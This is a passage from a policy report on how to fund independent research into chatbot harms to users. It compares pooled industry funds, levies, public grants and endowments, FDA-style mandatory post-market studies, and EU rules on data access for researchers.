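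OpenAI has since backed a project with stricter terms. In November 2026 it pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children, as described in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Under the network's charter, the research teams control their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. OpenAI's contribution is for tools to measure risks and opportunities, so it will be some time before anyone uses them to produce findings that might be unfavorable to the company.

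Publication and preregistration don't affect which studies get done. OpenAI received more than 1,000 proposals and had money for a fraction of them, so it could have influenced the evidence considerably by choosing what to fund, without changing any results. It might fund a comparison of this year's ChatGPT with last year's and turn down a comparison of ChatGPT users with people who don't use chatbots. Both studies could be excellent, but only the second would help show whether ChatGPT does harm. Letting outside scientists choose the studies would address this directly, and OpenAI could still pay for everything. Its panel for the teenage grants includes "advisors", but the company hasn't said who they are or whether they can outvote its staff.

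## Levies, pooled funds and public grants

A common fund takes the choice of studies away from the companies that pay for them. Each company contributes to the fund, voluntarily or because a law requires it. A board without ties to the companies appoints scientists, who decide which questions matter, invite proposals and pick the best. The researchers sign their contract with the fund instead of with a company, and the fund publishes the results whatever they are. OpenAI, for example, could not turn down a study that compared ChatGPT users with people who don't use chatbots, or punish the researchers by rejecting their next proposal.

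The arrangement can fail at any of these steps. Companies that help choose the fund's board may fill it with friends, and companies that pay voluntarily may stop after a bad result. A government that collects the money may spend it on something else. Developers may refuse to give the fund's researchers any usage data, even if the fund is rich and independent.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution, has worked roughly this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has paid about half of its core budget of roughly $10 million a year, and makers of vehicles and engines the other half. Carmakers had reason to join because a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act made them responsible for showing that new emission controls did not create unreasonable health risks, and a study that a carmaker ran alone would have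 persuaded few people.

The institute's board appoints two scientific committees. The research committee chooses the questions and the researchers, after hearing what the sponsors want to know. The review committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising studies, assesses each final report. The institute publishes the report and the assessment together, so readers can see the committee's doubts about any overstated finding.

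A dispute in the 1990s tested this. Harvard's Six Cities study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on the study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it let the institute arrange a reanalysis instead. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the team checked the confidential records and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original result, which meant that carmakers had helped to pay for a finding that supported stricter rules on pollution from their own products.

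The institute has also published results that suited industry. In 2002, researchers on another of its studies found that a setting in their statistics software had inflated their estimates. They had calculated that daily deaths rose by 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. The corrected figure was between 0.21% and 0.27%, depending on the method, and the institute published the new analyses the following year.

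Chatbots would be a harder subject. Exhaust from every make of car mixes in the same air, so a study of particles doesn't single out one carmaker. A study of chatbot users may well show that one company's product does worse than another's, which would give that company a strong reason to attack the finding or stop paying. The disputed records in the Six Cities case also belonged to a university that wanted to prove its work sound, and a developer may not have that motive.

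### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) set out the most detailed plan for a pooled fund in AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They worry that the small organisations that assess AI models depend on the companies that make them, much as the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen depended on Enron's fees when it overlooked signs of fraud at the company. Under their plan, each leading AI company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

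Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million, which they note is in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American company. Spending has since grown. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investments that year. If all of it counted, Amazon would owe about $100 million.

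The formula works less well for the companies that make the best-known chatbots, because they have rented much of their computing power, and rent is usually an operating cost rather than capital spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's expense for the first half of 2026. Anthropic would owe about $9 million for a full year if the fund counted all of that as capital spending, but might owe very little if it counted none.

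Long contracts complicate this further. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A 0.05% levy on that spending would raise $448 million over the life of the contracts. A workable rule would therefore have to state how it treats rented computers and in which year it counts them.

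The plan is also voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. They propose sanctions for companies that retaliate against an assessor, but a voluntary fund has few sanctions available. It could expel a company, though that would also end the company's obligation to pay. They hope that insurers will eventually charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments, and that liability laws will give companies a reason to want the discount.

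### Paying for studies of users instead

Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund for assessments of models, and several of its rules would have to change if it paid for studies of users. They suggest assessors should have a record in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and good internal security. A fund for user studies would need to look for experience in epidemiology, clinical work and research with children. Their plan also rotates assessors after a set period so that they don't grow too close to a company. That is sensible for an audit, but it would not work for a study in which one team has to follow the same people for five years. The fund could instead rotate the scientists who choose and review studies, and keep the research teams in place.

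The fund would also need reserves. If a company halved its building programme, its payment would halve too, even if thousands of study participants were still waiting for their second interview. The companies could commit to several years of payments in advance, or the fund could hold back part of its income in good years.

In one respect, pooled funds suit user studies better than model assessments. An assessor can test one company's model and bill that company. But people move between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a study of their health has to cover all three, and each company might reasonably refuse to pay for research on its competitors' customers.

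At $500 a person, $10 million would pay for 20,000 trial participants and $50 million for 100,000. One large company's $50 million payment would therefore cover the 47,000-person trial needed to detect a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 harm. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 harm would take 470,000 people and cost $235 million, nearly all of what five companies would pay in a year at $50 million each.

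A case-control study of the rarer harm would need far fewer people, but it would require reliable records of their chatbot use, which developers hold. A fund with $250 million a year could pay for the enormous trial but couldn't do the case-control study well without those records.

### Three to five per cent of research budgets

Matias and Epps, who criticised OpenAI's grants as too small, propose a much larger contribution of 3 to 5% of each AI company's annual research budget. They credit the idea to the sociologist Alondra Nelson and to the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Nelson's *An ELSI for AI* (2025) opens with recent harms, including a teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and notes the lack of comprehensive data on how often AI fails. According to Nerlich's *Participation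 at the core* (2025), Nelson also wants the people whom AI affects to have a central part in the work. That would give patients and parents, as well as scientists, some say over the research questions.

R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. At that rate, 3 to 5% of that spending would be about $580 million to $970 million a year from Anthropic alone. The lower figure is more than 80 times the total of OpenAI's two grant programmes and would pay for about 900 grants of the size that Matias and Epps regard as normal for mental health research.

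Researchers could not spend that much well in the first few years. The American ELSI programme had a budget of about $22 million in 2020, after three decades. AI companies' research budgets are so large partly because they include the computing power used to develop models, and a study of teenagers' sleep, for example, has no comparable expense. A much lower rate would be enough to fund good research on users. A levy of 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's research budget would raise about $19 million a year.

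The genome programme is a better guide to how well such a fund lasts. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces its history from 1988, when James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The share began at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH's genome centre, and the centre's successor was still spending slightly more than that in 2021. The US Department of Energy, the other American partner, set aside 3% of its own genome budget, but the 1993 law did not cover the department, and it eventually closed its programme for this research. The legal minimum probably helped the NIH programme last, though the two agencies also differed in other ways.

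The law protected the money better than the advisers' independence. A working group of outside experts originally steered the research and developed policy proposals. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for a collection of essays on behavioural genetics. Its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to be limited because it was not a free-standing commission. The other members resigned after an outside review recommended a new structure, and later advisory groups had a narrower role inside the NIH.

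Andrews also reported that Watson had once said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the 2008 American law against genetic discrimination and to evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended the patenting of natural human genes. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, which is a reason for some caution about these achievements, though the team is frank about the programme's failures.

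An AI company that ran its own 5% fund would have more control than Collins did, because it would be choosing research on a product it sells. The percentage would make OpenAI's grants bigger but not more independent. For the "genuinely-independent" science that Matias and Epps ask for, companies would have to pay the money to somebody else.

### Payments required by law

Britain replaced voluntary payments from gambling companies with a compulsory levy in April 2025, when the Gambling Levy Regulations took effect. Companies previously had to give something to research, education and treatment, but each decided how much, and some gave as little as £1. Ministers had had the power to impose a levy since the Gambling Act 2005.

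Online gambling companies now pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and most other gambling businesses pay less. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20%, or about £20 million, to research. UK Research and Innovation, the national science funder, leads the research programme, and the companies have no say in which projects it supports.

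The 2005 Act restricts levy spending to purposes such as addiction and other harm from gambling, so ministers can't divert the money to unrelated projects. But they can change the 50-30-20 split. Research could easily lose funding, because cutting it usually harms no one immediately, unlike cutting treatment. The scheme is too new to show whether this will happen or whether the studies will be any good. The levy also gives researchers no right to see gambling companies' account records, which would show who was losing money and how fast.

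Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, the European Commission charges platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The first year's fees totalled about €45 million. The money funds regulators' work, including staff who can investigate a platform, rather than a programme of independent research.

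Because no company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit, a company with millions of users and no profit pays nothing. Meta complained that profitable companies had to cover the difference. Meta and TikTok both challenged their bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. The court did not reject the fee itself, but the case shows that a small technical error can put a levy's income at risk.

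Profit would be a particularly poor basis for charging AI developers. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $60.4 billion, according to press reports of its audited accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. It would have owed nothing under the EU's cap. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Nolan explains that most of this was an accounting charge linked to the rising value of its convertible notes. A fee based on profit would therefore have fallen because the company became more valuable.

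The table applies each formula to Anthropic, using twice the company's spending for the first half of 2026 and four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

| Formula | Basis | Anthropic's payment for a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund: 0.05% | Computing and infrastructure, $17.9 billion, if all of it counts | $9 million |
| Genome model: 3 to 5% | Research and development, $19.5 billion | $580 million to $970 million |
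| British gambling levy: 1.1% | Revenue, $68 billion | $750 million, of which $150 million for research |
| EU supervisory fee: up to 0.05% | Profit | Nothing after a loss-making year |

Revenue looks like the best basis for a levy. Companies already report it, it doesn't disappear in a bad year, and it is somewhat related to how much people use the product. A single country could charge only on revenue earned there, so Britain would collect a small part of the $750 million. The levy would not need to match the gambling rate. A levy of 0.05% on $68 billion would raise $34 million, enough for the 47,000-person trial with about $10 million left over.

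### Public grants

Governments can also pay for research out of general taxation, so that it doesn't depend on payments AI companies could withdraw. The largest American example on chatbots and mental health is ARIA, an institute at Brown University that was awarded $20 million over five years by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It is one of five AI institutes that shared $100 million in July 2025.

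ARIA's main aim is to develop better AI assistants for mental and behavioural health. Ellie Pavlick, the computer scientist who leads it, also expects it to work on immediate dangers, such as replies that reinforce delusions, and to consider which systems should not exist. At the launch in November 2025, ARIA's researchers discussed how the systems reach their answers, how they adapt to different users, how to involve the public in their design, and how to rate their trustworthiness as a consumer magazine would (Brown University, 2025). This work may make future chatbots safer, but it would not count how many people today's chatbots have harmed.

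The grant is generous by academic standards, but ten institutions share it. Each gets an average of $400,000 a year, which also has to cover summer schools and training. Industry is involved despite the public funding. Google is one of ARIA's collaborators, and the bank Capital One is contributing $1 million. Capital One's money is unlikely to matter much, because the bank doesn't make a leading chatbot. But Google makes Gemini, so ARIA will need clear rules about what happens if its trust ratings put Gemini last.

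Political control is a greater danger to public grants. In spring 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants for misinformation research. The president's 2026 budget then proposed cutting the agency's funding by more than half. Nelson argued in *The administration is attacking America's opportunity engine* that the budget threatened American science. Congress rejected most of the cut, but a researcher planning a five-year study could hardly have counted on that. Research on whether chatbots mislead or manipulate people is close enough to misinformation research that a future administration could cancel it for the same reason.

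Government institutes have had similar trouble. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes how the US AI Safety Institute, with a budget of $10 million, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, less than two years after its creation. Britain renamed its own, much better funded institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Wallsten writes that the American body was "dismantled and repurposed", which is too strong, because it still tests models before release and published the 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues on monitoring AI systems in use. Britain's institute has since surveyed people about chatbots and emotional support. Both institutes survived, but new governments were able to change their purpose and remove the word "safety" from their names.

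In 2024 the British institute also opened a grant programme on AI's risks to society, with £4 million for the first round and up to £200,000 for each project. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, has since received $7.5 million from OpenAI. A separate nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer that grant. A developer is thus already paying into a research fund that a public body created. But OpenAI chose the amount and the subject, which is not what happens to ChatGPT's users. The company has put more into this fund than it offered in both of its own grant programmes on mental health and teenagers.

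### An endowment that donors can't take back

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, proposes that AI companies and foundations make a one-time gift of $250 million to a new research institution, so that it would not depend on annual budgets or donations. The money would be invested and provide about $12 million a year indefinitely. The donors would have no seats on the board, no veto and no right to take the money back. Trustees would serve overlapping terms, so that nobody could replace them all at once, and would have to disclose conflicts of interest.

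The donors could easily afford the cost. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $250 million every 32 hours. Meta set a precedent by using an irrevocable trust of $280 million to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Once Meta had given the money, it could not withhold it in response to a ruling it disliked, though it could decline to give more when the trust ran low.

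Donors to an endowment still influence how the institution begins. Somebody has to choose the first trustees, who choose the director, who hires the first scholars. Wallsten warns that the founders' choices will shape the institution more than any later declaration of independence. It would be safer for scientific academies or patients' groups to appoint the first board before any company donates. The institution should also be legally separate from any university. Wallsten points to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI risks, which had attracted millions of pounds from donors but closed in 2024 after conflicts with the university's administration.

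The fourteen resident scholars at Wallsten's institution would work on the theory of AI governance, such as how competition between companies affects safety and which international agreements governments could verify. They would not study chatbot users. He chose questions that don't require proprietary models or data because a body that depends on companies for access tends to avoid upsetting them. This is a good reason for a governance institute to do without company data, but researchers need that data to find out whether ChatGPT harms people.

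A $250 million endowment from AI developers, with an income of $12 million a year, would support a steady programme of surveys and clinical studies. Over four years, the income would pay for the 47,000-person trial with about half left over. However, researchers would still have to ask the developers for usage data. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) describes how such requests worked at Twitter, where Belli co-founded a team on the ethics of machine learning in 2017. Social media companies were then starting to open their internal data to outside researchers, but American law did not require it, and the companies could withdraw access whenever they liked. Developers who donated to an endowment could not take back their money, but they could also withdraw access to their data, leaving researchers with only what users were willing to tell them.

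## Studies required of the developer by law

Some regulators have the legal power to order a company to carry out a post-market study (a study of a product already on sale) and to act against the product if the company refuses. In the United States, the FDA has this power over drugs and medical devices. The FDA chooses the question, the company pays for and runs the study, and the FDA can publish the results. No regulator appears to have ordered such a study of a general-purpose chatbot.

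### How the FDA orders a study of a drug

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require drug companies to study the safety of their drugs after approval, under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can order a study when it approves a drug, or later if new safety information emerges. The study must concern a serious risk, such as death, hospitalization or lasting disability. It can measure a known risk, investigate signs of one, or look for an unexpected one that existing data make plausible.

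The FDA must consider cheaper methods before it orders a study of a drug. Under its draft guidance, *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), officials first ask whether reports of side effects and the agency's own analysis of electronic health data could answer the question. If not, they may order a study that observes patients without deciding who takes the drug. They may order a clinical trial, in which researchers assign the treatment, only if an observational study would also be insufficient.

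The FDA describes the study it wants, including which patients to study. The company writes the detailed protocol, proposes a timetable and revises both after the FDA's comments. The company can appeal the order, but the FDA doesn't need its agreement. The timetable normally includes dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report. The FDA keeps measuring progress against the original dates, even if it later accepts that the company needs more time.

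A company that misses a deadline without good cause breaks the law. Fines start at up to $250,000 per violation, can double every 30 days and can reach $10 million in a single proceeding. Even the maximum would be a minor cost for an AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue. A company in violation also may not ship the drug across state lines, which is a much stronger deterrent than the fines.

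### How the FDA orders a study of a device

Section 522 of the same law lets the FDA order a study of a medium-risk (class II) or high-risk (class III) medical device if its failure would probably have serious health consequences, if many children will use it, if it stays in the body for more than a year, or if it keeps people alive outside a hospital or clinic. For this purpose, the FDA counts anyone under 22 as a child.

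The question may come from injury reports, a recall or published research. The FDA sends the company a letter that identifies the device and the question, and the deadlines start from that letter.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Company submits a study plan | 30 days after receiving the order |
| FDA reviews the plan | 60 days after receiving it |
| Study begins | 15 months after the order |
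| Company finishes recruiting participants | 24 months after the order (recommended) |
| Company collects data | Up to 36 months, or longer if the company agrees or the study concerns children's growth or development |

eCFR's *Part 822—Postmarket Surveillance* (2002), the regulation that puts section 522 into practice, lists what the plan must contain. The company has to state its outcomes, number of participants, sources of data and statistical tests in advance. It then needs written approval for any change that would affect the validity of the data, so it can't quietly switch to a more flattering outcome halfway through. The person in charge must be qualified, but doesn't have to be independent of the company. FDA inspectors can copy the study's records, which the company must produce within 72 hours.

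Once the FDA has approved a plan, it can release the plan and later reports, except for trade secrets and patients' identities. According to the FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022), the agency may post the final results online with its own account of the study's strengths and weaknesses. If a company refuses to do the study, the FDA can seize the device, seek a court order or fines, or have the company prosecuted. A company that stops selling the device must still finish the study unless the FDA excuses it.

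### The EU's standing duty for devices

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, every manufacturer must plan how it will collect evidence about its device in use, whether or not officials suspect a problem. It must also follow up patients or justify not doing so. Makers of higher-risk devices must update a safety report at least once a year, and makers of medium-risk devices at least every two years. Certification organisations called notified bodies, which the manufacturer chooses and pays, check the evidence on riskier devices. The public gets a summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class.

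Under this system, manufacturers start collecting evidence before anyone has reported an injury, but they largely decide what to look for. This works better for routine monitoring than for investigating a specific suspicion that the manufacturer would rather not pursue. An FDA order is most useful in that second case.

### How many required studies get done

The FDA's record on drug studies is mediocre. Its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 1,636 required studies that were open in September 2024, of which 30% were behind schedule. Of the 885 ordered under section 505(o)(3), 25% were behind. The share on schedule overstates the companies' progress because it includes studies not yet due to start, which made up 38% of the open orders under section 505(o)(3).

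A better test is to follow all the studies that the FDA required in a single year. It required 316 in the 2018 fiscal year, including studies of children and of drugs approved early as well as safety studies. By September 2024, at least six years later, they stood as follows:

| Status | Share of the 316 studies |
|---|---|
| FDA accepted the study as complete | 35% |
| Company submitted a final report and awaited a decision | 6% |
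| Under way and on schedule | 10% |
| Not yet due to start | 4% |
| Behind schedule | 24% |
| FDA released the company from the study | 20% |

Some delays were justified, and the FDA releases a company from a study that has become impossible or would no longer be useful. Still, about six in ten of these studies had produced no final report after six years.

*Medical Devices* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 392 orders for device studies that the FDA issued under section 522 between May 2008 and February 2015. Companies had completed 8 of the studies and were still working on 40, of which 19 were delayed. The other 344 were inactive.

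Many orders became inactive for reasons other than failure. Companies had merged 108 of them into 13 larger studies, because the FDA had issued a separate order for each model of the same kind of device. In 12 cases, the company answered the question with public data. The FDA terminated another 95 because the question no longer mattered, for instance after the company changed what the device was for. The remaining 129 included orders for devices that companies had stopped selling. The orders may have helped push some of those devices off the market, which would protect future patients but leave people who already had the implant without an answer.

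Studies that the FDA ordered when it approved a device did better than those it ordered under section 522. Of 313 such studies, companies had completed 20% and were making adequate progress on 58%. The FDA has more leverage before it lets a company sell a device, which may explain part of the difference. But the comparison isn't fair, because most of the section 522 orders concerned metal hip implants and surgical mesh, which already had serious problems.

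FDA officials told GAO that recruitment was a major cause of delay. Patients and doctors have little reason to join a study of a device they can already get. AI developers should find recruitment easier because they can invite millions of users inside the app.

The FDA now rarely uses section 522. In April 2026, its *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* showed only 22 active orders, of which 12 were delayed and one was noncompliant. The FDA ordered Bayer to study its Essure birth-control implant in February 2016, and the study was still running more than seven years after Bayer stopped selling the implant in the United States. Four of the 22 orders covered software that sets insulin doses, so section 522 can already apply to software.

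The number is small partly because of policy. Under a 1990 law, makers of certain devices automatically had to do these studies. Congress later made the studies discretionary, and when the FDA wrote its current rules, it promised to order them only when necessary. But an agency can only react to problems it knows about, and GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024) found that the FDA had only begun to build a system that actively searches health data for harm from devices. A chatbot regulator that relied on news stories and lawsuits to learn of harm would probably order few studies too.

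### Whether health chatbots are medical devices

The FDA could use section 522 on a chatbot only if the chatbot were a medical device. American law defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify on its own, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA also leaves most low-risk "general wellness" products alone. An app that teaches breathing exercises for everyday stress would usually not be regulated, but one that claimed to treat an anxiety disorder would be.

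OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It lets users upload medical records and ask about test results, but OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a Petrie-Flom Center article by a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, argues that this disclaimer doesn't determine whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design, its distribution and what the company knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, so the article argues that diagnosis is one of the intended uses of a health product that lets them do so.

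The argument is plausible for ChatGPT Health but becomes weaker as it is extended to other products. People also diagnose themselves with search engines and medical encyclopaedias, and nobody regards those as devices. The article responds that ChatGPT Health tailors its replies to the user's own records, so the replies seem like a professional judgement. That distinction applies only weakly to ordinary ChatGPT and not at all to a companion chatbot that never mentions illness.

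The FDA has not adopted the argument. If it did, officials who wanted only a study of ChatGPT Health would first have to treat it as an unauthorized device, because a new kind of device goes into class III by default and the company can't legally sell it until the FDA authorizes it. They would then have to either remove it from the market or explain why they were letting it stay. A separate power to order studies of consumer AI would avoid this problem.

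The FDA has shown more interest in chatbots that openly offer treatment. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had yet authorized. The agency asked the experts to consider a hypothetical chatbot prescribed to adults with depression, then riskier versions, including one available without a prescription and one for children. They also discussed what to monitor after release. The committee can only advise, and rules based on this discussion would apply only to products with a medical purpose. A small company that honestly advertised a therapy chatbot might have to run studies for years, while the developer of ChatGPT would have no such duty, even though ChatGPT gave similar advice to far more people.

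### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to have a plan to monitor it throughout its life, and to collect and analyse data on its performance to check that it still complies with the Act. This is much like the EU's duty for medical devices. High-risk systems include those for listed uses, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. General advice and companionship are not on the list, so Article 72 doesn't cover most everyday use of ChatGPT.

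The duty also has little practical effect yet. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026, known as the digital omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 72 won't require a provider to compare its users with people who don't use the system, or to publish what it finds. A developer could comply by tracking error rates without learning whether anyone became ill.

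### What an order for a chatbot study could contain

If a legislature gave a regulator the power to order studies of chatbots, the regulator could usefully ask whether a chatbot's memory makes people with a history of psychosis or mania more likely to relapse. The evidence so far is mixed. Moore and colleagues found that adding hundreds of earlier messages made some harmful replies more common, while OpenAI reported that summaries of earlier safety-related conversations made ChatGPT's replies safer. Since nobody knows which effect is larger, a trial would be ethical with careful monitoring.

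| Part of the order | What it could require |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Psychiatric notes that link chatbots to worsening delusions, and company estimates that many users show signs of psychosis or mania |
| Population | Adult users with an earlier episode, who agree to link their usage data to their medical records |
| Main outcome | Admission to a psychiatric hospital within a year |
| Comparison | A random half use the chatbot with memory on, and the rest use it with memory off |
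| Version control | A record of the model, system prompt and settings behind every conversation |
| Stopping rule | An independent board compares the groups on fixed dates and can end the trial early |

The trial would be fairly small, because relapse is common in this group. If 20% of the people with memory on were hospitalized within a year, about 2,900 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16% with memory off. At $500 a person, it would cost about $1.5 million. An observational study couldn't easily replace the trial, because people who choose to switch memory off probably differ from those who leave it on. The regulator could therefore justify a trial even under the FDA's rule that cheaper methods come first.

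Version control would still let the developer improve the chatbot during the year, provided that every update reached both groups at the same time. An update that made all replies safer would then lower admissions in both groups, so the comparison would stay fair. If an update changed the memory feature itself, the researchers would have to analyse the periods before and after it separately. The order could let the developer fix an urgent danger immediately but require notice of the change within a few days.

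The stopping rule has to be strict. If memory had no effect, a board that checked the results five times and stopped as soon as the difference reached the usual 5% significance level would still find a difference about 14% of the time. Boards therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at early checks. They should also be able to stop the study over a single alarming case that the chatbot clearly caused.

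This trial wouldn't show whether people with a history of psychosis should avoid chatbots altogether, since everyone in it would use one. To find out, the regulator could order a second study comparing the health records of chatbot users with those of similar non-users. Under the FDA's existing practice, when two questions need different methods, the company should submit a separate plan for each, and the FDA tracks them separately.

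### Bans on companion chatbots as recalls

Some lawmakers would rather restrict companion chatbots now than wait years for a study. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) argues that proposals to ban these chatbots for children amount to product recalls. A companion chatbot could return once its developer had redesigned it, just as a recalled car or drug can return once its maker has fixed the problem.

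No American agency has the power to recall companion chatbots. Bernstein proposes giving that power to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body. Developers would eventually also need approval before launching new companion chatbots. Regulators would judge a product by its impact on health rather than its maker's intent, which would remove the main legal obstacle to covering ChatGPT. Recalls would be quick because developers could disable a harmful feature through a software update, as carmakers already fix some faults this way.

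Her best argument is that a company that makes its chatbot less addictive may lose users to one that doesn't, so few companies will go first. A recall power would set the same minimum for everyone. The same reasoning applies to studies. If a regulator ordered them from every large maker of companion chatbots at once, as the FDA did with makers of metal hips, no company would suffer for being the only one to look for harm.

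The comparison with recalls is less convincing for the bills themselves. The federal GUARD Act, one of Bernstein's examples, would bar minors from chatbots that simulate companionship. A developer could still offer children other chatbots, but it could not bring a companion chatbot back by proving it was safe, so for that product the Act is a ban. To work as a recall, the law would have to state what evidence would let the product return and allow somebody to collect that evidence. Bernstein suggests limited testing before a product returns, but she also wants proof that it doesn't disrupt children's social development, which could take many years to obtain.

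She also answers companies' complaints about the burden of monitoring by saying that they already collect the data. Developers do collect data on hours of use and conversations, but they don't routinely collect their users' hospital records or measure how children's friendships develop, so a regulator would have to order new research as well as the release of existing records.

### Objections to required studies

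The memory trial needs a feature to test, a group of people who may be at risk and an outcome to measure, none of which depends on what ChatGPT is for. The most common legal objection to requiring such a trial is that a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use. An order for a drug study can name an illness and a group of patients, while people use ChatGPT for homework and recipes as well as in a crisis. Intended use matters mainly because the FDA's authority depends on it under current law, and a new law could rely on evidence of actual use instead.

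Such a law would still need to limit when a regulator can order a study, because almost anything people spend hours on could affect their health, including novels and video games. The law could require specific signs of serious harm, a minimum number of users, and a finding that existing data couldn't answer the question. The first and third conditions come from drug law, and the second would spare small firms.

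Frequent updates are a harder problem. A company that took the full 15 months to start a study and the full 36 months to collect data would finish more than four years after the order. If its chatbot were updated as often as GPT-4o, it would have had about 21 major updates by then. Required studies therefore suit features that outlast individual models, such as memory and constant availability. A regulator could also set shorter deadlines than the FDA does, because developers already have the software to assign users to different versions.

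A developer might also remove the feature being studied before the study ends, and nobody could tell whether it had been harmful. Removing it could be good for users, but other companies might still offer the same feature. The order should at least require the developer to keep following the participants and publish the results up to the removal.

The most serious objection is that the company still runs the study. Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices tend to favour their sponsors. But a legal order removes several opportunities for bias. The developer can't refuse to study an awkward question or change the main outcome after seeing the data, and it can't easily suppress the report. If its lawyers advised it not to look for a harm, as lawyers at Meta allegedly did, they would be advising it to break the law.

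The company would still make many smaller decisions. In the memory trial, for example, people who relapse may stop answering the researchers' messages. If staff tried less hard to trace them in the group with memory on, that group would appear healthier than it was, even though every recorded figure was accurate. Inspectors could find this in the records only if they knew to look for it.

A legislature could largely solve the problem by making the developer pay for the study and letting the regulator choose a university team to run it. The developer would supply the usage data, and the university would hold the combined records and analyze them. Neither American law requires this arrangement. Under section 522, the company can appoint its own staff to run the study, and only the FDA has a right to inspect the underlying records. A scientist who doubts the published result, or wants to use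 the data to study a different question, needs the company's permission.

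## Legal access to company data

Researchers don't need a company's permission if the law gives them a right to its data. The European Union created such a right in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Researchers have so far used it mainly to request social media data, but from January 2027 it will also apply to ChatGPT. The United States has no similar law, although a bill in Congress would create a narrow one. Researchers can also get chats from users, who don't need the developer's approval to share them.

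### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can get data in two ways. They can ask a company directly for data that anyone can see on its site, such as public posts, but this is of little use for studying chatbots because almost nothing that people write to them is public. For non-public data, which could include chat records, they have to become vetted researchers, which means that a public authority has approved them to receive the data for a stated project.

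Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show they can keep the data secure, and promise to make their results free to the public. A psychiatrist with one of OpenAI's grants would have to disclose it, and the authority might doubt she was independent enough to study ChatGPT.

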